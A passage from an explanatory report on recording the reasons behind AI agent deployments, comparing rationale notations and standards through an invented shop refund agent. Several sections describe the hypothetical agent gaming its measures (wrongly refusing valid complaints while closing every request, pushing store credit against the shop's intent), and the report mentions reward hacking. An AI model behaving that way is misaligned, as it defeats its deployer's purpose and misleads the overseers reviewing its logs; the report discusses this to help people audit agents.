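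Explicit goals help in the same way when a goal changes. Lee imagines a team that chose a programming language partly because programs written in it would run on many kinds of computer, and then learned that the current version of their software was only a prototype. Portability no longer matters much, and the team can go straight to the arguments that relied on it. Explicit goals also let people dispute whether something should have been a goal.

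In *What's in Design Rationale?*, Lee and Lai judge DRL the most expressive of the existing representations. Lee designed DRL, so this is partly a self-assessment, but the language can certainly express more than IBIS or QOC. The 1989 paper left important parts unfinished, including how the plausibility of one claim should affect that of another. Lee expected that people could work this out themselves if necessary. The paper also criticises a rival model, by Jon Doyle, for demanding too much of the people who have to record everything. DRL might also demand too much of, for example, a shop manager who had to enter goals, claims and qualifications for a single refund limit.

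### Functional representation: how the parts produce the result

Functional representation comes from AI research on engineered devices and describes how a design works. A writer records the device's structure, the behaviour it causes, the function that behaviour performs, and why somebody wants that function. In the most formal versions, the behaviour is a series of states with a cause for each change from one to the next. *The 1992 Workshop on Design Rationale Capture and Use* (Lee, 1993) gives states, causal connections and annotations as examples of what completely formal records contain.

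If the shop wanted its customers to come back, the refund agent's description could begin like this:

- Structure: a language model, access to order records, and a refund tool with a $200 limit.
- Behaviour: a request arrives, the agent looks up the order, and it pays a valid refund of up to $200 or passes a larger request to a member of staff.
- Function: most customers get their money without waiting for staff.
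- Purpose: customers buy from the shop again.

This is the only one of the six notations with a fixed place for purpose, though a DRL user could enter it as a high-level goal. The reviewer who found the agent offering store credit first would see at once that its behaviour no longer matched the description, and could then ask whether customers who accepted credit were less likely to return.

The description has no place for the $100 and $500 options, so the reviewer would learn what the limit does but not why the shop preferred it to the alternatives. The causal chain is also less dependable than that of a pump or an electrical circuit, because a language model can respond differently to the same request. A writer can describe only what the model usually does.

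### The architecture decision record

Software teams today often use a much simpler format, the architecture decision record (ADR), which is a short text file about one significant technical choice. Michael Nygard proposed it in *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), an article for the software company Cognitect. He wrote that newcomers who are baffled by a past decision and don't know the reasons for it can only accept it blindly or change it blindly. If a project accumulates too many blindly accepted decisions, its developers become afraid to change anything.

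Nygard's form has five parts. In it, the refund limit could read:

- Title: ADR 4: $200 limit on refunds without approval
- Context: Nine in ten refund requests are for less than $200. Customers want a quick answer and staff have little time. The agent will sometimes pay a refund by mistake, and the shop can bear errors of up to $200.
- Decision: We will let the agent refund up to $200 without involving a person.
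- Status: Accepted
- Consequences: Most customers will get an answer at once. Staff will still handle about one request in ten. A single mistake can cost the shop up to $200.

An architecture decision record (ADR) describes the context in neutral language, including any conflicting pressures, and lists the decision's good and bad consequences. It should be no longer than two pages. If the team reverses its decision, it keeps the old record, marks it "superseded" and adds a reference to the replacement. A series of ADRs is a history of the team's decisions, but not of the debates that led to them.

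The original form has no section for rejected options. A manager who later suggests raising the limit to $500 would not learn from this record that the shop had already rejected the idea. Fowler (2026), in *Architecture Decision Record*, recommends listing all serious alternatives with their pros and cons. He also suggests recording how confident the team was and which changes should lead it to reconsider.

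ai-harness, a project that builds software for running AI agents, makes similar additions compulsory. The template in its *Architecture Decision Records* requires at least two options and a list of review triggers, the conditions under which the team must reopen the decision. It describes the triggers as the most important section and states that a decision is probably premature if nobody can name one. For the refund limit, one trigger might be that fewer than eight in ten requests fall below $200.

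### What a reviewer could recover from the three versions

Two years later, the reviewer of the refund agent might put the same questions to each version of the $200 decision.

| Question | IBIS | QOC | ADR in Nygard's form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone propose $500? | Yes, and somebody defended it | Unclear, since an analyst may have added it later | Unknown |
| What did the shop care about? | The reviewer has to infer it from the arguments | Speed, losses and staff time | The pressures in the context |
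| Which facts did it rely on? | Both, among the arguments | Both, if the analyst attached them | Both, in the context |
| What did it expect to happen? | Predictions for each option, among the arguments | Only good or bad marks | A list of consequences |
| Has the shop replaced the decision? | Only if someone linked a later issue to this one | Unknown | The status, if someone kept it up to date |

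Suppose prices have risen and only six requests in ten are now for less than $200. All three versions contain the original figure, provided the QOC analyst attached it, so the reviewer can see that the shop's assumption no longer holds. The effect is easiest to notice in the ADR, which records that the shop expected staff to handle about one request in ten. The logs show them handling four. Fischer and colleagues point out that designs often rest on mistaken predictions about use, which people can check later if someone wrote them down.

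IBIS and QOC are more useful for deciding what to do next. The reviewer knows from the IBIS version that the objection to the $500 limit was the cost of a single mistake, and that the limit's defender replied that large requests were rare. Large requests are now common, so the reply is much weaker and the objection stronger. But the benefits of a higher limit have grown too, since it could speed up as many as four requests in ten instead of one.

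None of the three versions would settle the reviewer's original problem with store credit. A shop could have chosen $200 for these reasons whether it wanted loyal customers or only wanted to spare its staff. All three start with how much the agent may refund, without recording why the shop should have an agent. Even a set of ADRs covering every setting could leave out the agent's purpose if each writer assumed that everybody knew it.

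### Ease of writing and ease of searching

Lee orders records of design reasoning by how formal they are, from notes in ordinary language, to templates with set types of entry, to fully formal descriptions. An ADR is close to ordinary notes, with a few headings to guide the writer. IBIS and QOC need more structure, and DRL needs still more.

Horner and Atwood describe an inherent trade-off in which stricter structure makes records easier to index and retrieve than free text, but harder to write. Moving the work from writers to readers may not help, because readers will ignore records that are too laborious to use, and writers will then see little point in producing more.

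Suppose the shop has fifty decision records, and after a bad year it can no longer bear a $200 error. It needs to find every decision that assumed it could. DRL's design includes a query for all the claims that depend on a given claim, which would produce the list directly. A reviewer searching ADRs for "bear" could miss a record that uses "absorb" instead. Chakrabarti's keyword search for reasons had the same weakness.

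A language model can reduce this problem by searching by meaning, much as the models in Zarzycki's census recognised reasons in any wording. But it cannot recover a dependence that nobody recorded. If the ADR for the 60-day rule does not mention the cost of errors, a model can only guess whether the rule depended on that cost too.

Structure can also improve what people write. A blank cell in a QOC table prompts the analyst to consider something they might never mention in a free-form note, and in Chakrabarti's experiment files stayed short with structured comments but not with free-form notes. But writers can only enter what the structure has room for. The reply about rare mistakes fitted easily into IBIS but had no natural place in the QOC table.

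Some formats are designed to be easy for both people to read and software to process. The Markdown ADR, or MADR, is a popular template for lightly formatted text. A March 2026 update to ozimmer.ch's *The Markdown ADR (MADR) Template Explained and Distilled* (2022) announced an ADR template in YAML, a format with named fields that people can read almost as easily and software can process much more easily. A program could use these fields to list every accepted decision that affects the refund tool, but it would still have to treat the reasons as ordinary prose unless the writer gave them their own fields.

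Another approach, incremental formalisation, spreads the work over time. Horner and Atwood explain that designers first record their reasoning informally while they work and later give it more structure. The shop's manager could write a paragraph about the $200 limit on the day of the decision, and a colleague could add the options, criteria and links the following week. If the colleague waits until the manager has left, they can structure only what the paragraph contains.

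## What a deployment record must contain

A notation gives the shop a way to write down its reasons, but someone still has to choose which reasons to record. One way to choose is to start from the review and work backwards. A later reviewer who has only the configuration and the logs will need answers to these questions:

- What outcome did the deployer want, and for whom?
- Who had the authority to want it?
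- Why does the agent have each of its permissions and limits?
- Which options did the deployer reject?
- What did the deployer assume about the world?
- What would count as failure?
- What should prompt a new review?

The deployment record needs a field for each answer. A field is worth the effort if a reviewer needs it to make some judgement about the agent.

### The outcome, and the people it is for

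Suppose the shop deployed its refund agent to settle valid complaints within a day. A reviewer who knows this no longer has to guess whether the shop wanted loyal customers, more revenue or fewer messages for its staff.

A record of the intended outcome is incomplete unless it says whom the outcome is meant to benefit. For example, a shop might deploy an agent to settle complaints quickly, and a customer might give up on a complaint after two offers of store credit. That is a small success if the shop wanted quick settlements to spare its staff, but a failure if it wanted them for the customer's sake. The logs look the same in both cases, so a reviewer who doesn't know whom the agent was meant to benefit cannot classify abandoned complaints.

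An agent can also affect people it was never meant to serve. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. The refund agent has a milder version of this problem when the purchase is a gift, because the person who complains about the fault is not the person who gets the money back. If the record mentions such people, the reviewer will know whose experience to check.

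### How specific a purpose must be

A manager might write "help customers" or "issue refunds" in the purpose field, but neither would work in practice. The table shows what a reviewer could conclude from each entry about four things the agent might do.

| What the agent does | "Help customers" | "Issue refunds" | "Settle valid complaints within a day" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers people who want money towards store credit | Arguable, since credit arrives at once | Failure | Failure |
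| Gives store credit to a customer who asked for it | Success | Failure | Success |
| Pays a claim that is plainly false | Arguable, since the customer is pleased | Success | No success, and a loss to the shop |
| Takes a week to pay a valid claim | Arguable, since the customer gets the money | Success | Failure |

A recorded purpose of "help customers" is too broad to settle any of the disputed cases. With "issue refunds", reviewers can reach a definite answer every time, but it only describes the task, so they would have to approve of paying a false claim and fault the agent for giving a customer something other than a refund, even when the customer asked for it.

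A draft purpose should pass two tests. The deployer should be able to name something the agent is permitted to do that would clearly defeat the purpose, and a different method that would still achieve it. "Help customers" fails the first test because it is too vague, and "issue refunds" fails the second because it is itself a method.

A purpose can start out general if the record then makes it precise. Nancy Leveson's *Integrating Safety into System Engineering* illustrates this mainly with TCAS II, a device on most commercial aircraft that warns pilots of possible collisions and tells them how to avoid them. One of its goals is to detect potential midair collisions in all weather and throughout navigable airspace. Engineers refine goals like this into testable requirements, such as protecting any two aircraft that approach each other horizontally at up to 1,200 knots.

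They do not always succeed. Another TCAS requirement is that reversals of the device's advice be "extremely rare", but Leveson could not find a definition of the phrase in the documents she had. The words "valid" and "settle" in the shop's purpose have the same weakness. Unless the record defines them, an agent could reject every doubtful complaint as invalid and still appear to succeed.

Deployers may also have reasons to word a purpose too narrowly or too vaguely. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, reports that some providers of general-purpose AI were already excluding high-risk uses from their usage policies to limit their exposure to regulation. A purpose written mainly for a regulator may be narrower than what the company actually wants. Inside a company, a vague purpose such as "help customers" is safer, because nobody gets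 blamed for failing to achieve it.

### The purpose and the measure used to track it

The shop can count valid complaints settled within a day only if someone judges which complaints were valid. Counting requests closed within a day is much easier.

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests in a month, 800 of them valid. It pays 700 of the valid requests, wrongly refuses the other 100, and correctly refuses the 200 invalid ones, each within an hour. It has closed 100% of the requests within a day, but settled only 87.5% of the valid ones. If the record contained only the target "close every request within a day", the reviewer would have to call the month perfect.

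*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem for systems that learn from feedback. It proposes a report with separate entries for performance metrics, which the system is optimised to improve or its designers use to tune it, and oversight metrics, which people monitor but keep out of the system's objective. The designers must explain why they chose each performance metric and why they left each oversight metric out of the objective. They must also describe known cases, from the same field, of "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing what people wanted.

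The shop could use the closing rate as a performance metric and the share of refusals that staff later reverse as an oversight metric. In the month above, the second metric would have shown the problem if enough customers had appealed. The record should list the purpose and its measures separately and explain how each measure could mislead.

### Who had the authority to decide

The reviewer might find that the shop's marketing team added an instruction to offer every customer a discount code before discussing a refund. If marketing was entitled to change the agent's purpose, then the shop changed that purpose; otherwise, the agent has been following an unauthorized instruction. The reviewer can't tell which from the instruction alone, because it would read the same in both cases.

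Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes an agent's owner from its principal. The owner keeps the agent running and can shut it down. The agent acts on behalf of the principal, a person or organisation, under a mandate that sets out what it may do and that the principal can revoke. The owner and principal can be different, as when a software vendor operates an agent for a client. The paper is purely theoretical, but the distinction matters in practice. If the shop rents its agent, the vendor can switch it off but has no say in whether customers should get cash or credit. Customers make requests to the agent, but it doesn't act on their behalf.

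The record must also list what each person was authorized to decide. The shop's customer service manager might be free to decide how the agent treats complaints, while only the finance manager can decide how much money it may risk. If the record has only one signature and the customer service manager later raises the refund limit, a reviewer cannot tell whether that manager had the authority to do so.

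### The reason for each permission and limit

Even a log full of approvals is weak evidence of what people intended, because people often permit more than they intend. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about the permissions they give to AI agents. They recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what its user intended, and they warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a settled preference. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. The participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

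The shop meant the store credit tool for customers who ask for credit. Unless the record includes that reason, a reviewer can't see that an agent that pushes credit on everyone is using a permitted tool in a way the shop did not intend.

*An Intent Specifications Model for a Robotic Software Control System*, by Navarro, Lundqvist and Leveson, shows how short such reasons can be. The paper covers a robot for waterproofing and inspecting the heat-resistant tiles on the Space Shuttle. Many of the requirements for the robot's movement software are followed by a line beginning with "Intent". One requirement puts the robot under human control after it starts up or recovers from a shutdown, and the stated intent is that only a person can judge, for instance, whether the area is free of obstacles. An engineer who later fitted a better vision system would know which claim to test before changing the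 rule.

If a permission is only a default, the record should contain an entry such as "default setting, not considered", so that the reviewer doesn't look for a reason that never existed.

The record also needs to distinguish limits that protect people from those that reflect temporary circumstances. Leveson separates a system's goals from constraints on how it may achieve them. For example, the aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS must not interfere with air traffic control, but that cannot be its goal, because the surest way to achieve it would be not to build TCAS. She then divides constraints into those that concern safety and those that do not. One constraint of the second kind is that TCAS must work with the transponders aircraft already carry, because airlines would not accept much new hardware. That constraint could be dropped if hardware became cheaper, but disrupting air traffic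 control would still be unacceptable.

The refund agent's 60-day rule resembles the transponder constraint. The shop refused refunds on orders older than 60 days because its payment processor charged a fee for them at the time. Suppose the agent must also send refunds only to the original payment method, which protects customers if a thief gets into their account. The instruction file lists both rules as prohibitions, without the reasons. A reviewer who doesn't know them might treat both rules as negotiable and expose customers to theft, or treat both as permanent and keep refusing late refunds years after the fee has ended.

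For each limit, the record should therefore state who would be worse off without it and what change in the facts could make it unnecessary. For example, the $200 limit protects the shop from large losses, but the right figure depends on prices and profits.

### What the deployer rejected

The shop may never have thought of offering credit first, in which case it might welcome the agent's habit, or it may have considered that policy and rejected it. A reviewer can tell which only if the record lists the options the shop rejected.

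The list should also show how far each rejection extends. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users distinguish between refusing a single action and ruling out a whole approach. The shop rejected a $500 refund limit under the conditions at the time, and could reconsider it if prices rose. It might have rejected credit-first offers on principle.

The main alternative a deployer rejects is usually not using an agent at all. Gilbert and colleagues require designers to compare a learning system with simpler alternatives, such as hand-written rules, and explain what they expect to gain. The shop, for example, could have used a web form with fixed rules. A reviewer who doesn't know why the shop rejected the form can judge whether the agent works, but not whether the shop still needs it. If the shop recorded that customers describe faults in too many different ways for a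 form to handle, the reviewer can check whether that is still true.

### What the deployer assumed about the world

The 1,200 knots in the TCAS requirement comes from an assumption that commercial aircraft fly at up to 600 knots, so two can approach each other at twice that speed. If aircraft started flying at 650 knots, anyone could work out that the figure should be 1,300. Leveson warns that when engineers do not document such assumptions, numbers tend to become "gospel" and everyone is afraid to change them.

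Some assumptions apply only for a set period. The TCAS engineers designed for up to 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, assuming that traffic might reach this density by 1990 and would not exceed it for the next 20 years. Anyone reading this after 2010 would know that the forecast period had ended.

Other assumptions concern how people will use a system. Pilots can turn off TCAS's instructions for avoiding other aircraft, and the designers assumed they would do this on the final approach to parallel runways. That assumption is linked to an audit procedure, because people tend to start using automation in ways its designers did not intend. The shop could link a similar procedure to its assumption that customers would bring up store credit themselves. Somebody could read a sample of conversations and note who mentioned credit first.

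A deployer should record only the assumptions that could plausibly become false and would change a decision if they did. The processor's fee meets both conditions. If the record includes it, a reviewer knows whom to call to find out whether the reason for the 60-day rule still exists.

### What would count as failure, and what should prompt a review

A deployment record must state the error rate the shop will tolerate. Suppose a reviewer finds that the agent wrongly refuses 3% of valid complaints, but doesn't know whether staff would have done better or worse. If the shop recorded at deployment that it would tolerate up to 5%, the reviewer can compare the two numbers. Otherwise they have to choose a standard after seeing the result, and they can choose one that supports whichever verdict they want.

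Averages are the wrong standard for some failures. In Leveson's approach, the customer and other interested parties first agree on what counts as an accident, meaning a loss so important that it must be central to the design. They may also rank accidents so that engineers know what to do when preventing one makes another more likely. The shop could decide that sending money to the wrong person is a failure even if it happens only once in two years.

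Wrong refusals are hard to find in the logs because they look much like correct ones. Customers are the people most likely to know that a refusal was wrong, so the record should explain how they can ask a member of staff to review it. Public documents about agents rarely cover this. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 of them, mostly research papers, and found clear information about an agent's access to tools in 40 and about records of its actions in 37. Only two clearly covered recovery from errors, and one covered how to contest a decision. The sample is not representative, because they chose documents with plenty of technical detail, and developers may have controls that the documents don't mention. But a shop that recorded only what these documents usually cover would probably leave out the customers' right to object.

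The last field lists the review triggers. Gilbert and colleagues combine a regular schedule with specific events, such as a metric crossing a safety threshold or a request from a group with the power to demand an audit. The shop's obvious trigger is a change in the payment processor's terms. Suppose the processor dropped its fee 14 months ago. A reviewer who finds this trigger in the record knows that the shop should have reconsidered the 60-day rule then, and that the agent has since been refusing late refunds without the original justification. Without the trigger, the reviewer might still discover that the rule is out of date, but couldn't tell whether the shop missed a review or never planned one.

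### Annex IV of the EU AI Act

*Annex IV* of the European Union's AI Act sets out the minimum contents of the technical documentation required for high-risk AI systems. These include the system's intended purpose, its key design choices with "the rationale and assumptions made", what it is designed to optimise for, foreseeable unintended outcomes, human oversight measures, and changes during its lifetime. Providers must also explain why their performance metrics are appropriate. Few other legal texts explicitly require someone to record a rationale.

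The requirement does not apply yet. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that its start date for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028. The amendment that changed the Annex III date kept Annex IV as the minimum content for the documentation. The version of the law in the European Commission's *Article 11* requires the documentation to exist before the system goes into service and to stay up to date, though smaller companies may use a simplified form. The Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission advises that the Act's rules for AI systems cover them. A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

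A company could follow Annex IV in full and still leave out the purpose in the sense used here. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends, including its context and conditions. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. For the refund agent, the intended use might be "answering refund requests from a shop's customers", which would still describe an agent that pushes store credit. If the shop bought the agent from a vendor, the definition would also refer to the vendor's intention rather than the shop's.

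Annex IV does not require providers to name the person who decided to create the system, although it requires responsible people to sign test reports. It covers trade-offs only where they concern technical solutions for meeting the Act's requirements, so providers need not mention other options they rejected. They must describe their plan for monitoring the system after release, but they need not name the events that would make them reconsider a decision.

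### Reward Reports, intent specifications and a list for agents

Reward Reports date from 2022, before most companies had agents built on language models. Gilbert and colleagues wanted a document that would change as a system kept learning. They tried the format on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released that August, and raised questions such as which outputs would make the designers take the chatbot offline and who could veto its public operation. Of the formats compared here, this one provides most fully for later reviews, including a log of each change and the reason for it.

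Its weakness for the shop is its focus on what a system learns to optimise. It has detailed entries on rewards, algorithms and training data, but none for why an agent was given a particular tool or spending limit. A deployer who sets up an agent by writing instructions may never work with a reward function. The report must also name the organisation responsible for the system, but it need not name the person who had the authority to choose its goal.

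An intent specification, the format in Leveson's chapter, arranges a system's documents in seven levels: project management, purpose, design principles, architecture, detailed design, physical implementation and operation. Navarro and colleagues explain that each level gives the reasons for the one below it. An engineer can follow links from a piece of code up to the requirement and hazard that explain it. The shop would not need seven levels, but it could link each line of its instruction file to an entry in the record.

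Of these formats, intent specifications are the best for recording assumptions and the reasons for individual limits. They have no set place for rejected options, so a writer would have to include those in the rationale. They also have no set place for recording who had the authority to set the goals. Contracts and regulations may show this in an aircraft project, but a shop may have only the manager's memory.

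AWS's *AGENTSUS03-BP03 Maintain comprehensive specifications for agents and agentic systems* requires every agent to have a specification that covers its business purpose, operational boundaries, decision criteria and escalation paths. The guidance warns against treating a configuration as just code without capturing the reasoning behind it, but none of the four required fields is for that reasoning. It also recommends keeping the documentation and the configuration in a single file so that they cannot become inconsistent. This keeps the description accurate, but if someone changes an instruction without thinking about the agent's purpose, the documentation will change with it.

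| Field | Annex IV | Reward Reports | Intent specifications | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome wanted | Only the intended use and what the system optimises for | Yes | Yes | Business purpose |
| Who had authority | No | Organisation and contact only | No | No |
| Reason for each permission and limit | Key design choices only | Technical choices only | Yes | Boundaries, without reasons |
| Rejected options | Some trade-offs | Alternatives to the learning system | No set place | No |
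| Assumptions | For key design choices | Expected effects and validity of measurements | Yes, with links to audits | No |
| What counts as failure | Unintended outcomes and expected accuracy | Known failure modes and required standards | Accidents and hazards | No |
| What prompts a review | Monitoring plan, without named events | Schedule and named events | Changes, incidents and failed assumptions | Behaviour that departs from the specification |

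All four omit authority, perhaps because their designers expected readers to know who was in charge. That is reasonable while the people who deployed the system are still there.

### The refund agent's record

The shop could have written the following on the day it deployed the agent. The details are invented, like the rest of the example.

Refund agent: deployment record, 2 December 2024

- Purpose: Settle valid complaints within a day. A complaint is valid if the goods were missing, faulty or different from their description. It is settled when the customer has the money, or another remedy that they asked for.
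- For whom: Customers with valid complaints. We also expect to save staff time, but that is not why we are doing this.
- Authority: The customer service manager chose the purpose and may change it. The finance manager approved the $200 limit and must approve any increase.
- Measures: Each month, staff read 50 conversations and count how many valid complaints the agent settled within a day. We also track how many requests it closes, but wrongly refused requests count as closed too.

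| Permission or limit | Reason | Whom it protects | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can read order records | To check what the customer bought, when, and at what price | Does not apply | A narrower form of access |
| Can refund up to $200 | See ADR 4 | The shop, from losses it cannot bear | Prices or profits |
| Pays only to the original payment method | Someone else may have got into the account | Customers | Nothing we foresee, so do not relax it to save time |
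| Refuses refunds on orders older than 60 days | Our payment processor charges a fee on later refunds | The shop, from the fee | The processor's terms |
| Can give store credit | For customers who ask for it, for example because their card has expired | Does not apply | Evidence that customers want us to suggest it |

- Rejected: A web form with fixed rules, because customers describe faults in too many ways. Hiring more staff, because we could not cover evenings. Offering store credit first, because people who are owed money would take it as a refusal. We reject this last option on principle, even though it would keep more revenue. For other refund limits, see ADR 4.
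- Assumptions: Nine in ten requests are for less than $200. About one valid complaint in fifty concerns an order older than 60 days. Customers who get a quick settlement are more likely to buy from us again, though we have not tested this.
- Failure: The agent settles fewer than 90% of valid complaints within a day for two months in a row, wrongly refuses more than 5% of them, regularly steers customers towards credit, or sends money to the wrong person even once.
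- If a customer disagrees: They can ask for a member of staff to look again. We count how many refusals staff reverse.
- Review if: The processor changes its terms, fewer than eight in ten requests are for less than $200, staff reverse more than one in twenty refusals in a month, or someone gives the agent a new tool.

The reviewer who found the agent offering most customers store credit can now judge whether it should have. The shop intended credit only for customers who asked for it. It had considered having the agent offer credit first but rejected the idea, and it had listed steering customers towards credit as a failure. The reviewer still needs to check whether these customers had asked for credit.

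The record also shows that the 60-day rule conflicts with the purpose. The agent refuses even a valid complaint about a 70-day-old order. The shop knew this and accepted it to avoid the fee, expecting the rule to block about one valid complaint in fifty. If the fee no longer applies, the purpose is a reason to drop the rule.

No record can anticipate everything an agent will do. Suppose the agent started offering partial refunds to customers willing to keep slightly damaged goods. The record doesn't mention partial refunds, so the reviewer would have to judge them by the purpose of the deployment and ask whether the customers regarded the matter as settled. The definition of "settled" would help somewhat, since it depends on what the customer asked for.

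### What to leave out

The refund agent's record fits on about two pages. If it had included the reason for every sentence in the system prompt and a summary of every meeting, it could easily have been ten times as long, and the shop would probably never have finished it. In *The value of design rationale information*, Falessi, Briand and colleagues consider that full documentation of design rationale takes too much effort to write, maintain or read for systematic use in industry. Three of the same researchers, Falessi, Cantone and Kruchten, had argued earlier in *Value Based Design Decision Rationale Documentation* (2008) that writers should include only what a record's intended use requires.

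In the later study, Falessi and colleagues ran two experiments with 75 master's students and found that the value of a piece of information depended on its category and on what the reader was trying to do. A record with only the items that the students had needed at least half the time contained about half as many items as the full one.

A deployment record is easier to tailor because it has one main use, but how often an item will be needed is sometimes a poor guide to whether to include it. A reviewer may need the reason for the payment-method rule only once in ten years, when someone proposes dropping the rule for convenience, but customers could lose money if that reason is missing. The shop should therefore keep the reason for any limit that protects people, however rarely it expects anyone to look it up, and apply the halfway rule to the rest of the record.

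The record can also leave out anything the reviewer will find elsewhere. The wording of the instructions is in the configuration and the agent's actions are in the logs, so copying either into the record only creates a second version that can become outdated. The same is true of a separate intent profile, if the shop later writes one so that software can check the agent's behaviour. The comparison of refund limits already has its own decision record, so a link to it is enough.

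The record need not explain choices that would not affect anyone's judgement of the deployment. For example, even if the shop discussed at length whether the agent should sign its messages with a first name, a reviewer does not need the reason for the decision unless customers might mistake the agent for a person.

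## Why design rationale was seldom recorded, and whether it helped

The shop in the example wrote its deployment record on the day it deployed the refund agent. Few real organisations have recorded their reasons so fully, although researchers have long offered them ways to do it. Horner and Atwood asked why far more papers described systems for recording design rationale than reported success with them. Burge (2008), in *Design Rationale: Researching under Uncertainty*, found many people who recommended recording rationale, but also many reasons to expect that designers wouldn't do it.

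Horner and Atwood sort the obstacles that can keep a designer's reasons from reaching the readers who need them into five groups. The examples below are invented.

| Group | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | People cannot think of every option, so their reasoning has gaps before anyone records it | Nobody at the shop thinks of partial refunds |
| Capture | Someone has a reason but does not write it down, by accident or on purpose | Two managers agree the refund limit over the phone |
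| Retrieval | A reader cannot find the reason, or needs one that the writer thought irrelevant | The reason for store credit is in a folder about expired cards |
| Usage | A reader finds a reason but cannot tell whether it still applies | The record describes what shoppers want, but most customers are now businesses |
| Organisational | Nobody gains anything by writing or reading records | The shop praises the manager for launching the agent and never asks for a record |

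### No good moment to write

Designers often leave their reasons unrecorded without meaning to hide them. Horner and Atwood cite Donald Schön's observation that designers mostly reflect on their work when something breaks down or surprises them. They see no need to write down their reasons while the work is routine, and when something goes wrong, the problem takes all their attention. If they wait until it is over, they may have forgotten what they discussed, and some of them may have left.

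Some knowledge is also hard to put into words, whenever someone tries. An experienced employee at the shop might sense that a complaint is false without being able to explain how they can tell, so they could not add this to the record's definition of a valid complaint.

Recording rationale can also take time away from designing. In *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale* (1997), Sutcliffe and Ryan spent about twenty minutes teaching QOC, a notation of questions, options and criteria, to around a dozen software designers from one company, then gave them fifteen minutes to sketch a safety device for a gas jet. The designers spent 31% of their discussion on the notation and 24% on alternative designs. At one point they debated whether "handling power failure" was an option or a criterion.

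The notation also changed what they recorded. They wanted to note that a year's work on software might not be worthwhile for a contract of that size. They could not see how to express this in QOC, so they recorded two criteria instead, low product cost and low development cost. A later reader would learn that cost mattered, but not that the size of the contract determined whether the work was worthwhile.

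Eight months later, Sutcliffe and Ryan asked the designers whether they had used QOC since. None of the seven who replied had, and none expected to. Five said they had lacked the opportunity, since most of their work extended existing software. Others complained that even small problems produced huge diagrams, or that the method took too much time for what it gave them. All but one used some other design notation, so they were not hostile to methods in general. But the trial was a hard test for QOC, because the training was short, the notation probably took longer because it was new to the designers, and no manager had pressed anyone to use it.

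### The writer pays and someone else benefits

The designers' complaint about time makes more sense if a record mostly saves other people's time. In *Groupware and Social Dynamics* (1994), Grudin examined why software for groups so often failed, starting with the question of whose time it saved. One of his examples is a calendar program that finds a free hour for a meeting, which works only if everybody keeps their calendar up to date. The manager who calls the meeting saves time, while everyone else does extra work for little return. Many people therefore didn't maintain their calendars, and the feature went unused.

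Horner and Atwood apply the same argument to design rationale, where designers do the writing but later readers benefit. A deployment record is an extreme case, since the reader may read it after the writer has left the organisation.

A record can save the shop time overall without being worth the time of the manager, the only person who can write it. In an invented example, the refund agent's record takes the manager 2 hours to write and would save a later reviewer 24 hours of reconstruction. If there is a 50% chance that such a review ever happens, the shop can expect to save 12 hours, six times as long as the record took to write. The manager saves time only if they do the review themselves. If they put the chance of that at 5%, their expected saving is 0.05 × 24 = 1.2 hours, which is less than the 2 hours of writing.

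Sharing the benefit more evenly would not be enough. Grudin cites a model by Markus and Connolly in which everyone would gain from a shared database, but each person does best by letting others update it. If everyone does this, the database stays empty. Similarly, ten managers who would all benefit from one another's deployment records could end up writing none.

Reducing the writer's work can leave more work for the reader. An organisation can instead make recording the rationale part of somebody's job. Grudin notes that companies do this for large, expensive systems, where management has a lot at stake, but much less often for small ones. A refund agent that one manager set up in a week looks like a small system.

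A more promising approach is to make the record useful to its writer immediately. Chakrabarti's AI maintainers seemed to make better choices when they had to state a reason, even one that nobody would read. If people respond the same way, part of a record's benefit comes when it is written. The shop could also have the finance manager read the record before approving the refund tool, so that the customer service manager would need it to get the agent running.

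People do come to accept some shared tools. *Revisiting Grudin's eight challenges for developers of groupware technologies 30 years later* (Duckert and Bjørn, 2024), a study of work at two companies, describes groupware as essential infrastructure that has become part of the daily routine. But a shared calendar is useful right away, even to the people who keep it up to date. Records of design reasoning have no such everyday use unless someone creates a use for them.

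### Reasons that people prefer not to record

People also leave out reasons they know. Horner and Atwood describe designers who fear someone will use the information against them, who have worked around an official procedure, or who don't want others to scrutinise their decisions. An organisation may want to keep its reasoning from competitors or the public.

Grudin reports that a management group considered using an issue-based information system, the kind of notation this research had produced, to record its arguments, counter-arguments and decisions. The manager wanted the group to project a strong sense of consensus, and it was politically unacceptable to keep a permanent record of who had opposed what. The group abandoned the plan because the system would have created such a record.

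The refund agent's record includes an estimate that one in fifty valid complaints would come too late for a refund. A reviewer needs this figure to judge whether the 60-day rule is still justified. But a cautious manager might well delete it, because a customer's lawyer could use it to show that the shop knew it would turn away people with valid complaints. It would be safer for the shop to write "The rule may affect a small number of orders", but that would be nearly useless to the reviewer.

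A manager who is afraid of blame may fill in every field with reasons that sound good and leave out the guesses, the objections and the known drawbacks. These omissions are harder to notice than the blank fields left by a manager who ran out of time, because the record looks complete and the decision looks wiser than it was. Meeting minutes can mislead in the same way, since people who disagree sometimes say nothing to avoid a confrontation, and a reader may then conclude that everybody agreed.

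Making the record compulsory does not remove the fear. Grudin describes a work management system in which any employee who reported a "priority problem" received automatic requests to send progress reports to the chief executive. Employees stopped reporting problems. When the system alerted its administrator to the inactivity, employees wrote a program that periodically opened files and changed their dates, which stopped the alerts. If the shop required managers to list the known harms of each agent and sent every list to the chief executive, many of the lists would probably be blank.

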